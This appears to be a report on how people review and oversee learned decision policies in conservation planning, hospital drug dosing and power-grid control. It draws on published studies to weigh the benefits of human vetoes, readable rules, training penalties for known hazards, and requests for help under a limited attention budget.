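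### CAPTAIN and the choice of protected areas

Choosing where to put nature reserves is a larger problem, with thousands of sites and species. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN, a system that learns to choose sites within a limited budget. It trains in a simulated landscape where species spread, compete and die out as human disturbance increases and the climate changes. At each step, a neural network scores every site using features such as its price and the number of unprotected species there.

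In 250 simulations, CAPTAIN protected 26% more species on average than random choice when it received a full survey at every step. The gain was 24.9% with the less accurate records that volunteers might collect, and 20% with one perfect survey at the start. Frequent rough monitoring was therefore more useful than a single exact count.

The researchers also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used planning software, which normally searches for the cheapest set of sites that meets given targets. When both chose all the sites at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of simulations and reduced species losses by 9.2% on average. When both added one site at a time and CAPTAIN received regular surveys, it did better in 77% and reduced losses by 18.5%. CAPTAIN had trained on landscapes from the same simulation software, which probably gave it an advantage.

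A test on real maps covered 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The task was to protect at least 10% of every species' range with a budget for at most 10% of the land. The researchers made 50 versions of the data, filling the gaps at random in each. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of these versions, and Marxan did so in at most 2%. The test compared plans and didn't measure whether any trees would survive.

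The choice of reward affected the results more than the choice of software. When Silvestro and colleagues rewarded CAPTAIN for the amount of land it protected, it selected the cheapest sites. It protected 27.6% more land than random choice but lost 13.6% more species. A reviewer could have caught this mistake by reading the reward, without understanding the neural network.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version to the Atlantic Forest of South America. This version chose 30% of the region for restoration under three rewards, all of which also favoured low costs. The ranges in the table come from 30 runs in which the researchers filled in missing data differently each time.

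| Main goal in the reward | Predicted carbon gain (tonnes per hectare) | Species with no restored habitat | Overlap with the carbon plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 69–70 | 42–55 | 100% |
| Carbon and biodiversity equally | 54–59 | 3–16 | 63% |
| Biodiversity | 30–37 | 2–8 | 34.5% |

Giving biodiversity equal weight cut the predicted carbon gain by about a fifth and left far fewer species without habitat. That looks like a good trade-off, but it is a value judgement that more training cannot settle. The plans also depended on guesses, and across the 30 runs the carbon plans overlapped by 94% but the biodiversity plans by only 74%. When the researchers added random errors to the carbon and cost data as well, the overlap fell as low as 51%. A reviewer could reasonably start by approving the sites that appear in nearly every run and ask for better data on the rest.

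Simulated tests can also be too easy. In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) trained versions of CAPTAIN to protect 583 marine species around New Zealand. They wanted plans that would still work in bad futures, so they trained one version only on the worst quarter of outcomes. It did no better overall, because their simulator produced no bad futures. Ten patterns of disturbance all left the same number of species in each category of risk. They say the simulator needs several climate scenarios or stronger disturbances before this training can be useful. A reviewer cannot conclude from these results that a plan would survive a severe marine heatwave.

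None of these CAPTAIN figures comes from reserves that a government created based on the tool's recommendations. Guevara, Rowden and Silvestro (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Assist Marine Spatial Planning*, found that using CAPTAIN could drastically change where New Zealand puts its marine reserves, but they describe their work as a proof of concept and say that human expertise remains essential. Quintero Ossa and colleagues likewise intend such tools to inform people's decisions, and note that their model leaves out the legal and political steps needed to turn a mapped area into a reserve.

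### Who defines the problem

A minister who chooses between the three Atlantic Forest plans has the final say, but researchers have already chosen the rewards, the 30% share and the definition of a threatened species. Chapman and colleagues (2022) argue that these earlier choices are a form of power. The people who write the reward can favour one group's interests, and those who decide which rewards and models to consider set the agenda. Defining the states and actions gives people what Chapman and colleagues call "world-making" power, because it shapes what everyone else takes for granted.

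In a fishery, for example, a policy that observes only the number of cod can't respond to what happens to the seals that eat them. If its only action is to set an annual quota, closing the spawning grounds in spring will never be among the options. Officials may approve the best quota without noticing that someone else ruled out the closure. Chapman and colleagues worry most that elected officials who rely on a private company's platform will let the company define the problem, even though the officials still make the decision.

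The same is true of conventional models. The Tallapoosa managers considered only four ways of releasing water, which excluded any others. *Comparison of Marine Spatial Planning Methods in Madagascar* (2012) found that when Marxan was set to protect 30% of each habitat and species, fishers lost twice as much catch as under a simpler method of classifying areas. When the researchers lowered the target to 16.3%, to match the simpler method's level of protection, the losses were similar. Whoever chose the target was therefore also deciding how much the fishers would lose. *Artificial Intelligence in Aquatic Biodiversity Research*, a 2025 review, also notes that planning results depend on subjective targets, goals and cost assumptions.

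Chapman and colleagues largely accept this reply. They say that the power to define problems already exists and that reinforcement learning passes it to new people. In their view, reinforcement learning differs because reviewers can't question a learned policy as they can a more transparent model.

That is partly true. Reviewers can run a learned policy on any case, and if it has only three inputs, they can plot it. With thousands of sites and species, they can see what the policy does in each case they try but have no general account of why. However, the reward and the list of actions are written in the code, which makes them easier to examine than a committee's unspoken priorities. The power argument is a good reason to review the problem definition carefully, but it applies to Marxan nearly as much as to CAPTAIN.

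### Responsibility when a stock collapses

Opacity could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Chapman and colleagues imagine a company facing a negligence claim over harm that followed from its policy's advice. The claimant would have to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. The company could reply that its software changes as it interacts with the environment, so outside forces caused the bad decision and no developer could have foreseen it. If courts accepted this argument, developers would have less reason to be careful.

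The defence is much weaker for a policy that developers froze before use, because nothing in the environment has changed it since. Review before use can weaken the defence further. Suppose a developer trains a policy with a growth rate of 0.4, and a reviewer's test at 0.3 shows the stock disappearing in 13 years. Neither the developer nor the officials who saw the result could then easily call a collapse unforeseeable, and no one would have to explain the neural network to prove that it was foreseeable. If nobody ran the test, the dispute would be about whether a careful developer should have run it, a familiar kind of question in negligence cases.

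Chapman and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is to involve the people affected, through interviews, surveys, focus groups and shared mapping, and to let them audit the algorithm. This gives them a say in how the problem is defined. Fishers could tell the developers that a quota of zero would ruin them, or that they would prefer a spring closure to a lower quota. They don't need to understand neural networks to do this, and the decisions are slow enough to leave time for consultation. But consultation won't make people agree, so somebody must still decide on trade-offs such as how much carbon storage to give up for a rare tree.

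The second remedy is open data, open software and a record of how the developers trained the policy. Outsiders could afford to repeat the training for the systems described here, despite concerns about the expense. The fishery policies took less than two hours to train on commercial graphics processors, and the New Zealand plans took between 19 and 58 hours. A university or a fishing association could retrain a policy with a different growth rate and see whether its advice changed. A reviewer would probably learn more from this than from reading the code, but the developers would have to share their simulator.

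The third remedy is to clarify who is accountable, with help from environmental lawyers and research on auditing algorithms. It is the least developed of the three because Chapman and colleagues don't say who should be responsible. An agency could start by naming the people who approve the model, the reward and each year's quota, and by deciding in advance which survey results would lead it to suspend the policy. These remedies need not reduce the catch or the number of species saved. They mainly take staff time, which is easier to justify for an annual quota than for a water temperature.

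### Whether readable policies perform worse

Review would be much easier if the policy were a short rule that people could read. Using such a rule seems to lower performance on some problems but not others. In the walleye study, written rules matched neural networks on both total catch and steady catch. Written rules did worse in the fishery with two harvested species, but the researchers tested only very simple ones, and the learned policy's moving thresholds look simple enough to write down. People could use a network to discover a strategy and then manage the fishery with a readable version of it.

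Simple rules look less promising for restoration planning. In simulations by Silvestro and colleagues, rules such as restoring the sites with the largest number of threatened species relative to their cost did substantially worse than CAPTAIN. Such a rule can pick ten sites that all protect the same species, whereas CAPTAIN's inputs include how many species the sites chosen so far leave unprotected. A better rule could also count unprotected species, so some of the gap may come from the particular rules tested rather than from requiring a rule that people can read.

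Software can also search for readable rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a simple rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company also valued the rule because engineers could understand and debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily.

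So a readable rule can perform well in a demanding commercial system. However, the 0.7% measures the rule's benefit to Google, not how it performs against a neural network trained for the same job. To find out how much performance, if any, a fishery would lose by using a readable rule instead of a network, researchers would have to search for the best readable rule as thoroughly as they train the network, and give both the same information.

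Readability also doesn't make the underlying model correct. "Catch 100 tonnes a year" is easy to read, but it empties the example fishery if the growth rate is 0.3. Readability helps because a biologist who doubts the growth rate can see at once what the rule would do.

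## When human overrides help and when they harm: drug dosing in hospitals

Fishery managers can review a policy once and then rely on it for years, whereas hospital doctors can check a dosing policy's advice at the bedside, one dose at a time. A doctor's veto can protect the patient from a wrong dose, which could be fatal, but it can also harm the patient by blocking a good one.

### The break-even condition

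Suppose a policy recommends doses, and a doctor can stop any of them and prescribe something else. Six quantities decide whether the veto helps:

- *p* is the share of recommendations that are harmful, meaning worse for the patient than what the doctor would prescribe instead.
- *c* is the share of harmful recommendations that the doctor stops.
- *f* is the share of good recommendations that the doctor stops. These are the false overrides.
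- *L* is the average loss that the doctor avoids by stopping a harmful one.
- *G* is the average gain that the patient forgoes when the doctor stops a good one.
- *k* is the cost of reviewing one recommendation.

As for the cooling-plant operator, the harm prevented must exceed the harm from false overrides, but the cost of review now counts too. The veto pays if

$$pcL>(1-p)fG+k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{fG+k}{cL+fG}$$

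The condition requires measuring lives, side effects and staff time on one scale, which is hard to do in a hospital. It also treats each decision as a choice between accepting a recommended dose and stopping it, although doctors often move the dose only part of the way towards the recommendation.

If doctors catch mainly the worst errors, *L* should be averaged over only the errors they catch, which makes the veto worth more than an average over all errors would suggest. *c* may also fall as the policy improves, because a doctor who almost never sees a harmful recommendation may stop looking for one. The condition also counts only the current decision. If the policy learns from overrides, as some robots do from people's noisy corrections, a false override can also affect later patients.

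### A simulated ward round

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports how often doctors would stop good and bad dosing recommendations from an AI. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors took part, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw the AI's recommended doses, and prescribed again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

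Of the 228 recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 unsafe. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe ones (95% confidence interval 75–91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21–37%). The paper's abstract reports that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases where doctors only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped those recommendations too. But doctors also asked for a second opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the benefit of these requests should be weighed against the time they take.

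Doctors with less than five years' experience stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 83% for more senior doctors, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. Their safety record therefore depended partly on having someone to ask, and colleagues may be hard to reach at night.

The experiment also tested social pressure. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had initially stopped.

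### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The doctors therefore noticed that something was odd about the unsafe advice.

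The screen also showed four explanations of each recommendation. One showed how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. A third listed the five most important inputs, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most influenced the advice. Doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. With so few doctors, this difference could be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a real effect. Doctors who rated an explanation as useful did not look at it more.

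They also did not look back significantly more at the chart or the monitor after seeing unsafe advice, possibly because they had just chosen a dose themselves and could compare it with the recommended one. This comparison quickly catches wild errors, but it also flags large disagreements in which the policy is right.

### Why the unsafe doses were easy to spot

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a real policy, and they defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. They acknowledge that this may have made doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be in practice.

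The unsafe advice given to the eye-tracking group was extreme. Before the doctors saw any advice, their norepinephrine doses typically differed from the group's average by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The unsafe recommendations differed from the doctors' final doses by 0.30 on average, more than seven times as much. A real policy would probably also make smaller mistakes, and doctors would miss more of those.

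Other conditions also favoured the doctors. They had no deadline and took about five minutes per patient. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. A doctor who sees one unsafe recommendation in 200 on a busy night shift is likely to be less alert.

### How bad a policy must be for the veto to pay

With *c* = 0.83, *f* = 0.29 and no burden from review, the veto does more good than harm if more than about 3.4% of recommendations are harmful, assuming a harmful one does ten times as much damage as stopping a good one. If the two do equal damage, the threshold is about 26%. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 recommendations and gives the net result in units of *G*.

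| Share of recommendations that are harmful | Harmful ones stopped | Good ones stopped | Net result if *L* = 10*G* | Net result if *L* = *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 287 | −204 | −279 |
| 5% | 42 | 276 | +140 | −234 |
| 10% | 83 | 261 | +569 | −178 |
| 30% | 249 | 203 | +2,287 | +46 |

At 5%, about 87% of the doctors' overrides are wrong, but the veto still helps if harmful doses are ten times as damaging. To judge a veto, a hospital therefore needs to know how much harm the correct overrides prevented, as well as how many overrides were wrong.

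If doctors caught only half of the harmful recommendations, because real errors are subtler, the first threshold would rise from 3.4% to 5.5% and the second from 26% to 37%. If each review caused a loss of a tenth of *G*, the original thresholds would rise to about 4.5% and 35%.

The 29% is also an unreliable measure of false overrides. In this experiment, "safe" meant that a dose was reasonable, not that it was better than the doctor's own choice. The doctors' initial doses varied widely even for the same patient, and nobody knows the best dose in sepsis. If a doctor stopped a safe dose and gave an equally good one, the patient lost nothing. In that case *G* would be close to zero, and a veto that took little time would be worthwhile even for a very accurate policy.

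### An insulin trial in which doctors accepted almost everything

Blood glucose is easier to study than sepsis because doctors can measure the result of a dose within hours. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a randomised trial in three Shanghai hospitals with 149 adults who had poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. Senior endocrinologists chose the insulin doses for one group. Software recommended the other group's doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors confirmed or rejected them on their morning rounds.

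Over five days, patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the other group. The estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 8.0) could easily be due to chance. The results did show that the software group did not do worse by more than six points, the margin the researchers had set in advance. No patient in either group had a glucose reading below 40 mg/dL, which counts as severely low.

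Doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the trial mainly compared the software's doses with those of senior doctors. Eight rejections among 75 patients are unlikely to have changed the group's average much, so the trial cannot show whether letting doctors reject doses helped.

The trial's *Study protocol* explains that the software used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to learn from hospital records and mimic the doses that senior endocrinologists had prescribed. This is not reinforcement learning, because the software did not search for doses that would earn a higher reward. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different computational approaches in this field.

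*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the same group of Shanghai hospitals that does use reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a model to predict how a patient's glucose responds to insulin, then used it to train a dosing policy. They also trained the policy to copy clinicians so that its doses stayed within a reasonable range. In a trial with 16 patients, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day, and doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The trial had no control group, so it can't separate the policy's effect from that of several days of hospital care.

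### Accuracy or inattention

Doctors might accept 98.9% of recommendations because the recommendations are good or because the doctors have stopped checking them. The acceptance rate doesn't show which. It would be the same whether the eight rejected doses out of 760 were the only harmful ones, were eight of 40 harmful ones, or were all good. In the first case the doctors caught every harmful dose, in the second they missed four out of five, and in the third their overrides did only harm.

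Other evidence favours accuracy as the main explanation. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same software, found that the software's doses differed from doctors' recorded doses by an average of 6.9% in test data, or about 1.4 units on a 20-unit dose. Doctors had little reason to reject advice so close to what they would have ordered, and in that study they accepted 97.8% of it. Glucose control in the randomised trial was also good, which would be unlikely if doctors had been accepting many bad doses.

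None of this shows that they would have caught a rare bad dose. A hospital could test this by occasionally displaying a dangerous dose on purpose, as Festor and colleagues did, with a safeguard that withdraws it before a nurse can inject it. This would give the hospital an estimate of *c* from its own wards.

Wang and colleagues' earlier tests show the same ambiguity. Endocrinologists found about 70% of the policy's advice acceptable when they first reviewed it at the bedside. At a second review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%. The researchers attribute the increase to growing trust. But trust can grow faster than the evidence for it, and a doctor who has seen 50 good doses may check the next one less carefully.

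The time spent on review also matters more when rejections are rare. The doctors in the randomised trial reviewed 95 recommendations for each one they rejected. If a review took 30 seconds, each rejection took about 48 minutes of doctors' time. That much time is easy to justify if the rejection prevented a serious overdose, but hard to justify if it changed the dose by one unit. The reviews may have added little time, though, since the doctors were visiting these patients anyway.

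Besides relying on doctors' attention each morning, the trial required two independent chief physicians to review the software's doses whenever a patient's glucose became dangerously high or low. If they disagreed with the software, the patient left the study and returned to ordinary treatment. This kind of audit cannot prevent the first dangerous reading, but it focuses expert time on the patients most likely to have received a bad dose.

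### Nurses who overruled insulin software

Evidence on real overrides comes from intensive-care units where nurses follow insulin software that also does not use reinforcement learning. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, a study in Graz and Zurich, nurses overruled 59 of the software's 3,285 recommendations (1.8%). In 54 of the 59, they gave less insulin than the software advised. Their reasons included large changes in the dose and simply feeling uneasy about it. Over a few hours, too little insulin is usually safer than too much, so these overrides look more like caution than inattention, but caution can also leave glucose too high.

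*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) compared software-guided insulin dosing with nurses' own dosing in 1,550 patients. Patients spent 67.0% of the time in the target range with the software and 47.1% without it. The software also prompted nurses to measure glucose more often, every 2.3 hours instead of every 3.0, so better dosing may not explain the whole improvement. Nurses could overrule any recommendation, and in 147 cases they changed the recommended insulin rate by at least one unit an hour. Only 14 of those changes (9.5%) were justified.

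Only 14 of the 147 changes nurses made to the software's doses (9.5%) were justified, but the changes could still have reduced harm overall. If review adds no other burden, each justified change had to prevent, on average, at least 9.5 times as much harm as each unjustified one caused. This is possible if the justified changes prevented severe low glucose and the others left a patient slightly above target for two hours. Without an estimate of both harms, we can't tell whether the changes helped overall.

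The software helped least in Leuven, the hospital where researchers had developed it from local practice. On a 100-point scale that penalises readings outside the target range, it improved the typical patient's score by 3.6 points in Leuven, 10.1 in Hasselt and 15.1 in Amsterdam. Nurses' own dosing kept average glucose within the target range only in Leuven. An unjustified override therefore probably harmed patients more in Amsterdam than in Leuven, because the software had a larger advantage over nurses' own dosing there.

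### Building known hazards into training

Developers can also try to make the policy recommend fewer dangerous doses in the first place. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy whose estimated benefits critics have questioned. With expert clinicians, they defined four hazards:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure
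- giving the highest vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) are both low
- giving the most fluid to a patient who has normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and a large build-up of fluid already

The original reward depended only on whether the patient survived for 90 days. The researchers subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the hazards, then retrained the policy. They chose 30 by trial and error because it was large enough to change the policy's behaviour.

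In 984,269 recorded situations, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original policy would have made 20,079. The retrained policy, which had a penalty that discouraged these decisions without forbidding them, would have made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than clinicians but only about 6% fewer than the original policy.

An operating limit could have forbidden all four, but that would have harmed some patients. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. Clinicians also left very low blood pressure untreated 54% of the times it occurred, often in patients who were otherwise relatively well. Some of these decisions were surely mistakes, but a definition that classes more than half of doctors' decisions in these situations as hazardous probably includes some reasonable ones. A strict limit would then also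 override some sound decisions, and nobody at the bedside could correct those errors.

The researchers' figures don't establish their conclusion that the usual trade-off between safety and performance is "not really apparent" here. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for clinicians, but the new score includes the penalties, so the value would have fallen somewhat even if the same patients had survived. The estimates also come from past records, which cannot show how many patients would live under either policy.

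Unlike a veto, penalties in training affect every recommendation, including those at night, and take no time at the bedside. But they cover only the hazards that someone listed in advance, whereas a doctor may notice that a patient has heart failure and can't tolerate more fluid.

Making a policy safer can make a veto less useful. Suppose 8% of recommendations are extreme errors, of which doctors stop 83%, and 2% are subtle errors, of which they stop 30%. They also stop 29% of the good recommendations. If *L* is ten times *G*, the veto gains 0.46 units of *G* per recommendation. If retraining then removes all the extreme errors, the same veto loses 0.22 units per recommendation, because the remaining errors are rare and hard to see. Patients are still better off than before retraining, but they would benefit more if doctors stopped fewer recommendations. A hospital that improves its policy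 should therefore measure its doctors' stopping rates again.

### When people and AI do better together

Few experiments measure *c* and *f* for learned dosing policies, but many compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The best evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the earlier of the two meta-analyses of human and AI teams. It is not specific to reinforcement learning, but in more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a doctor does with a recommended dose.

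Combinations of people and AI performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, but 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same AI accuracy and interface for several tasks. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% and the two together 90%. The AI was wrong equally often in both tasks, so *p* was the same. People helped with the birds because they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 pictures. With the reviews,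 they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

The insulin trial suggests that software and senior endocrinologists dose about equally well on the endocrinologists' own wards, but a junior surgeon checking the same software might resemble the people judging hotel reviews.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. In the newer one, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its output, although they treat this as an idea for future experiments to test. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) may help explain the disagreement. It reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also learned whether their decisions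 had been right, and with worse teamwork when they did not. Because this compares different experiments, other differences between them could be responsible.

If the pattern is real, overrides are more likely to help with insulin than with sepsis treatment. A doctor who rejects an insulin dose can see the patient's glucose by the next meal and gradually learn which software errors to look for. In sepsis, a patient may die after good treatment or recover after bad treatment, and the doctor never sees what the rejected dose would have done, so years of experience with a dosing policy might teach the doctor very little about when to override it.

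### A correct recommendation that looks wrong

A policy can improve on a doctor's decisions only when it recommends something the doctor would not have done, and doctors are most likely to override those recommendations. Festor and colleagues (2025) call a version of this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system gives better advice on average but is sometimes wrong, and doesn't give doctors the context that would help them tell when it is wrong.

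Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 match what the doctor would have prescribed, 15 are surprising but better, and 5 are surprising and harmful. A doctor who stops every surprising recommendation catches all the harmful ones and stops only 16% of the good ones. Both rates are much better than in the simulated ward. Yet every patient receives what the doctor would have prescribed without the policy, so the hospital gains nothing from using it.

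The doctor may still be acting sensibly. If a harmful dose does ten times as much damage as missing a better one, accepting all 20 surprising recommendations would do 50 units of harm and 15 of good. With that ratio, stopping them all is the right choice whenever more than one in 11 is harmful, unless the doctor can tell them apart. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, accepting all 20 would do ten units more good than harm, and stopping them all would be the wrong choice.

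Developers can avoid surprising doctors by training a policy to stay close to existing practice, as Wang and colleagues did. This makes false overrides less common and less harmful, but it also limits how much the policy can improve on the doctors it copies. The approach makes most sense for bringing a specialist's usual dosing to wards without one.

A doctor can also reduce the risk of a surprising recommendation by following only part of it. If the recommendation is to double the norepinephrine dose, the doctor could raise it by a quarter and watch the blood pressure for a few minutes before raising it further. This works less well for fluids, which are hard to remove once given.

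A randomised trial would help more, because it can show whether one kind of surprising advice is usually right before a doctor has to judge it at the bedside. OVISS, for example, recommends vasopressin for far more patients than doctors now give it to. If a trial confirmed that this saves lives, doctors would have good reason to accept the advice even when it differed from their own judgement, and hospitals could write it into their guidelines.

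## When the policy should ask for help: power grids and limited attention

A doctor who checks every insulin dose spends most of that time on doses that need no change. Deferral avoids this because the system hands only a few decisions to a person. Power grids look well suited to deferral. A grid controller may act every five minutes, and most of its decisions are routine, but a few bad ones can black out a city.

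Grid operators have to keep every transmission line below the load at which it overheats. If one line fails, its power flows onto other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Operators can relieve a line by changing how much each power station produces, which is expensive, or by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations, which costs almost nothing (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). The possible switching combinations are so numerous that they are hard to search with conventional optimisation, so researchers have tried reinforcement learning.

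### The value of a request

A request for help is worth making if the person's intervention improves the expected result by more than the attention costs:

$$\text{value of asking}=Q_{\text{person}}(s)-Q_{\text{continue}}(s)-c$$

*Q*ₚₑᵣₛₒₙ(s) is the expected return if a person steps in at state *s*, *Q*_continue(s) is the expected return if the policy continues, and *c* is the penalty for using the person's attention, including the effect of whatever they neglect in the meantime. The formula applies the break-even condition for overrides to a single decision.

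In the following invented example, an operator's attention costs as much as a rise of two percentage points in the risk of a blackout.

| Situation | Blackout risk if the policy continues | Blackout risk if an operator steps in | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overload that a call to a power station could relieve | 60% | 20% | Yes |
| A chain of failures that has gone too far to stop | 60% | 59% | No |
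| Two planned outages that the policy has never seen together | 10% | 2% | Yes |
| Two switching plans that work equally well | 1% | 1% | No |

High uncertainty is a reason to ask for help only if the outcome depends on the choice and the operator is likely to choose better than the policy. A policy that asked whenever it was unsure which action was best would ask about the two equally good plans. Asking whenever the risk exceeded 50% would waste the operator's time on the unstoppable failure and miss the unfamiliar outages.

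Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters for language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. They replayed each task to the same point and tried every option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, or quitting. When the agent's estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing the task over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Even a perfectly accurate risk score cannot separate these cases. Correcting the agent's confidence score to match the true success rate almost exactly did not improve its decisions about when to ask for help.

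When they used the same information to predict how well the expert would do, instead of whether the agent would fail, the average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model as the helper, a controller trained on the results of interventions handed over fewer tasks (35% instead of 48%) and succeeded on more (45% instead of 37%) than one that relied on the risk of failure. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, and none of these tests used human helpers. A grid company could not put its staff through thousands of replayed emergencies, but it could use exercises in a training simulator to estimate roughly how much they help.

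A request for help must also change what the person does. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The supervisor thinks the shelf has a 30% chance of being damaged. The grab gains 430 units if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it is damaged, so she expects a gain of 49 and lets the robot proceed. The robot's sensors can detect damage that she can't see. If the robot finds damage and asks for help, but she treats the request as routine, she will still approve the grab and the load will fall. She will stop the robot if she knows that it asks only when it has found damage.

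The robot's requests lose this credibility if it asks too often. With Tong's payoffs, the supervisor should stop the robot only if the chance of damage is above 34%. Suppose 2% of shelves are damaged and the robot asks about every damaged one. The supervisor should then act on its requests only if it asks about fewer than 4% of the sound shelves.

### The 2021 competition

The French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network in 2019. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) added alarms and an *attention budget* to the 2021 edition, which attracted 100 participants. The budget models human attention as a limited supply that shrinks with each request for help and refills slowly.

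Each agent ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, with more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. A week ended in failure as soon as the grid could no longer supply all its customers. The agent could warn an imaginary operator under these rules:

- An alarm cost 1 unit of attention, and the agent could not send one with less than 1 unit left.
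- The budget refilled by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3.
- An alarm had to name one of three areas of the grid.
- An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and ideally 35 minutes before.

An agent therefore needed 16 hours to regain one alarm. Marot and colleagues chose the time window because an operator needs time to study the problem, but a warning more than an hour ahead is not selective enough.

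The total score gave a weight of 0.7 to the cost of operating the grid and 0.3 to alarms. An agent received 100 alarm points for surviving the week and −200 for failing without a valid warning. If it warned *d* minutes before a failure, the published results fit this rule:

$$100\left[1-\left(\frac{d-35}{25}\right)^2\right]\times F$$

*F* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the square, but without it the formula does not reproduce the paper's table of results.) An alarm raised 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scored 42.7.

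| | Winner (xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid warnings that named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little attention for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

The two agents kept the grid running equally often, and alarms accounted for more than half of the winner's lead. The winner searched up to four actions ahead and sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would clear the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and ran low on its attention budget. In one January week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. The winner survived that emergency and failed near the end of the week, after giving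 20 minutes' warning.

Judging by the scores, eight of the nine valid warnings named the wrong area, which is no better than guessing among the three areas. An operator who received one of those eight would have started by studying the wrong part of the grid.

In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the agent sent an alarm, but only 10 minutes before the blackout. This often happened just after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. The agent could have checked in advance whether the grid would survive the loss of that line, even though it could not know when the opponent would attack.

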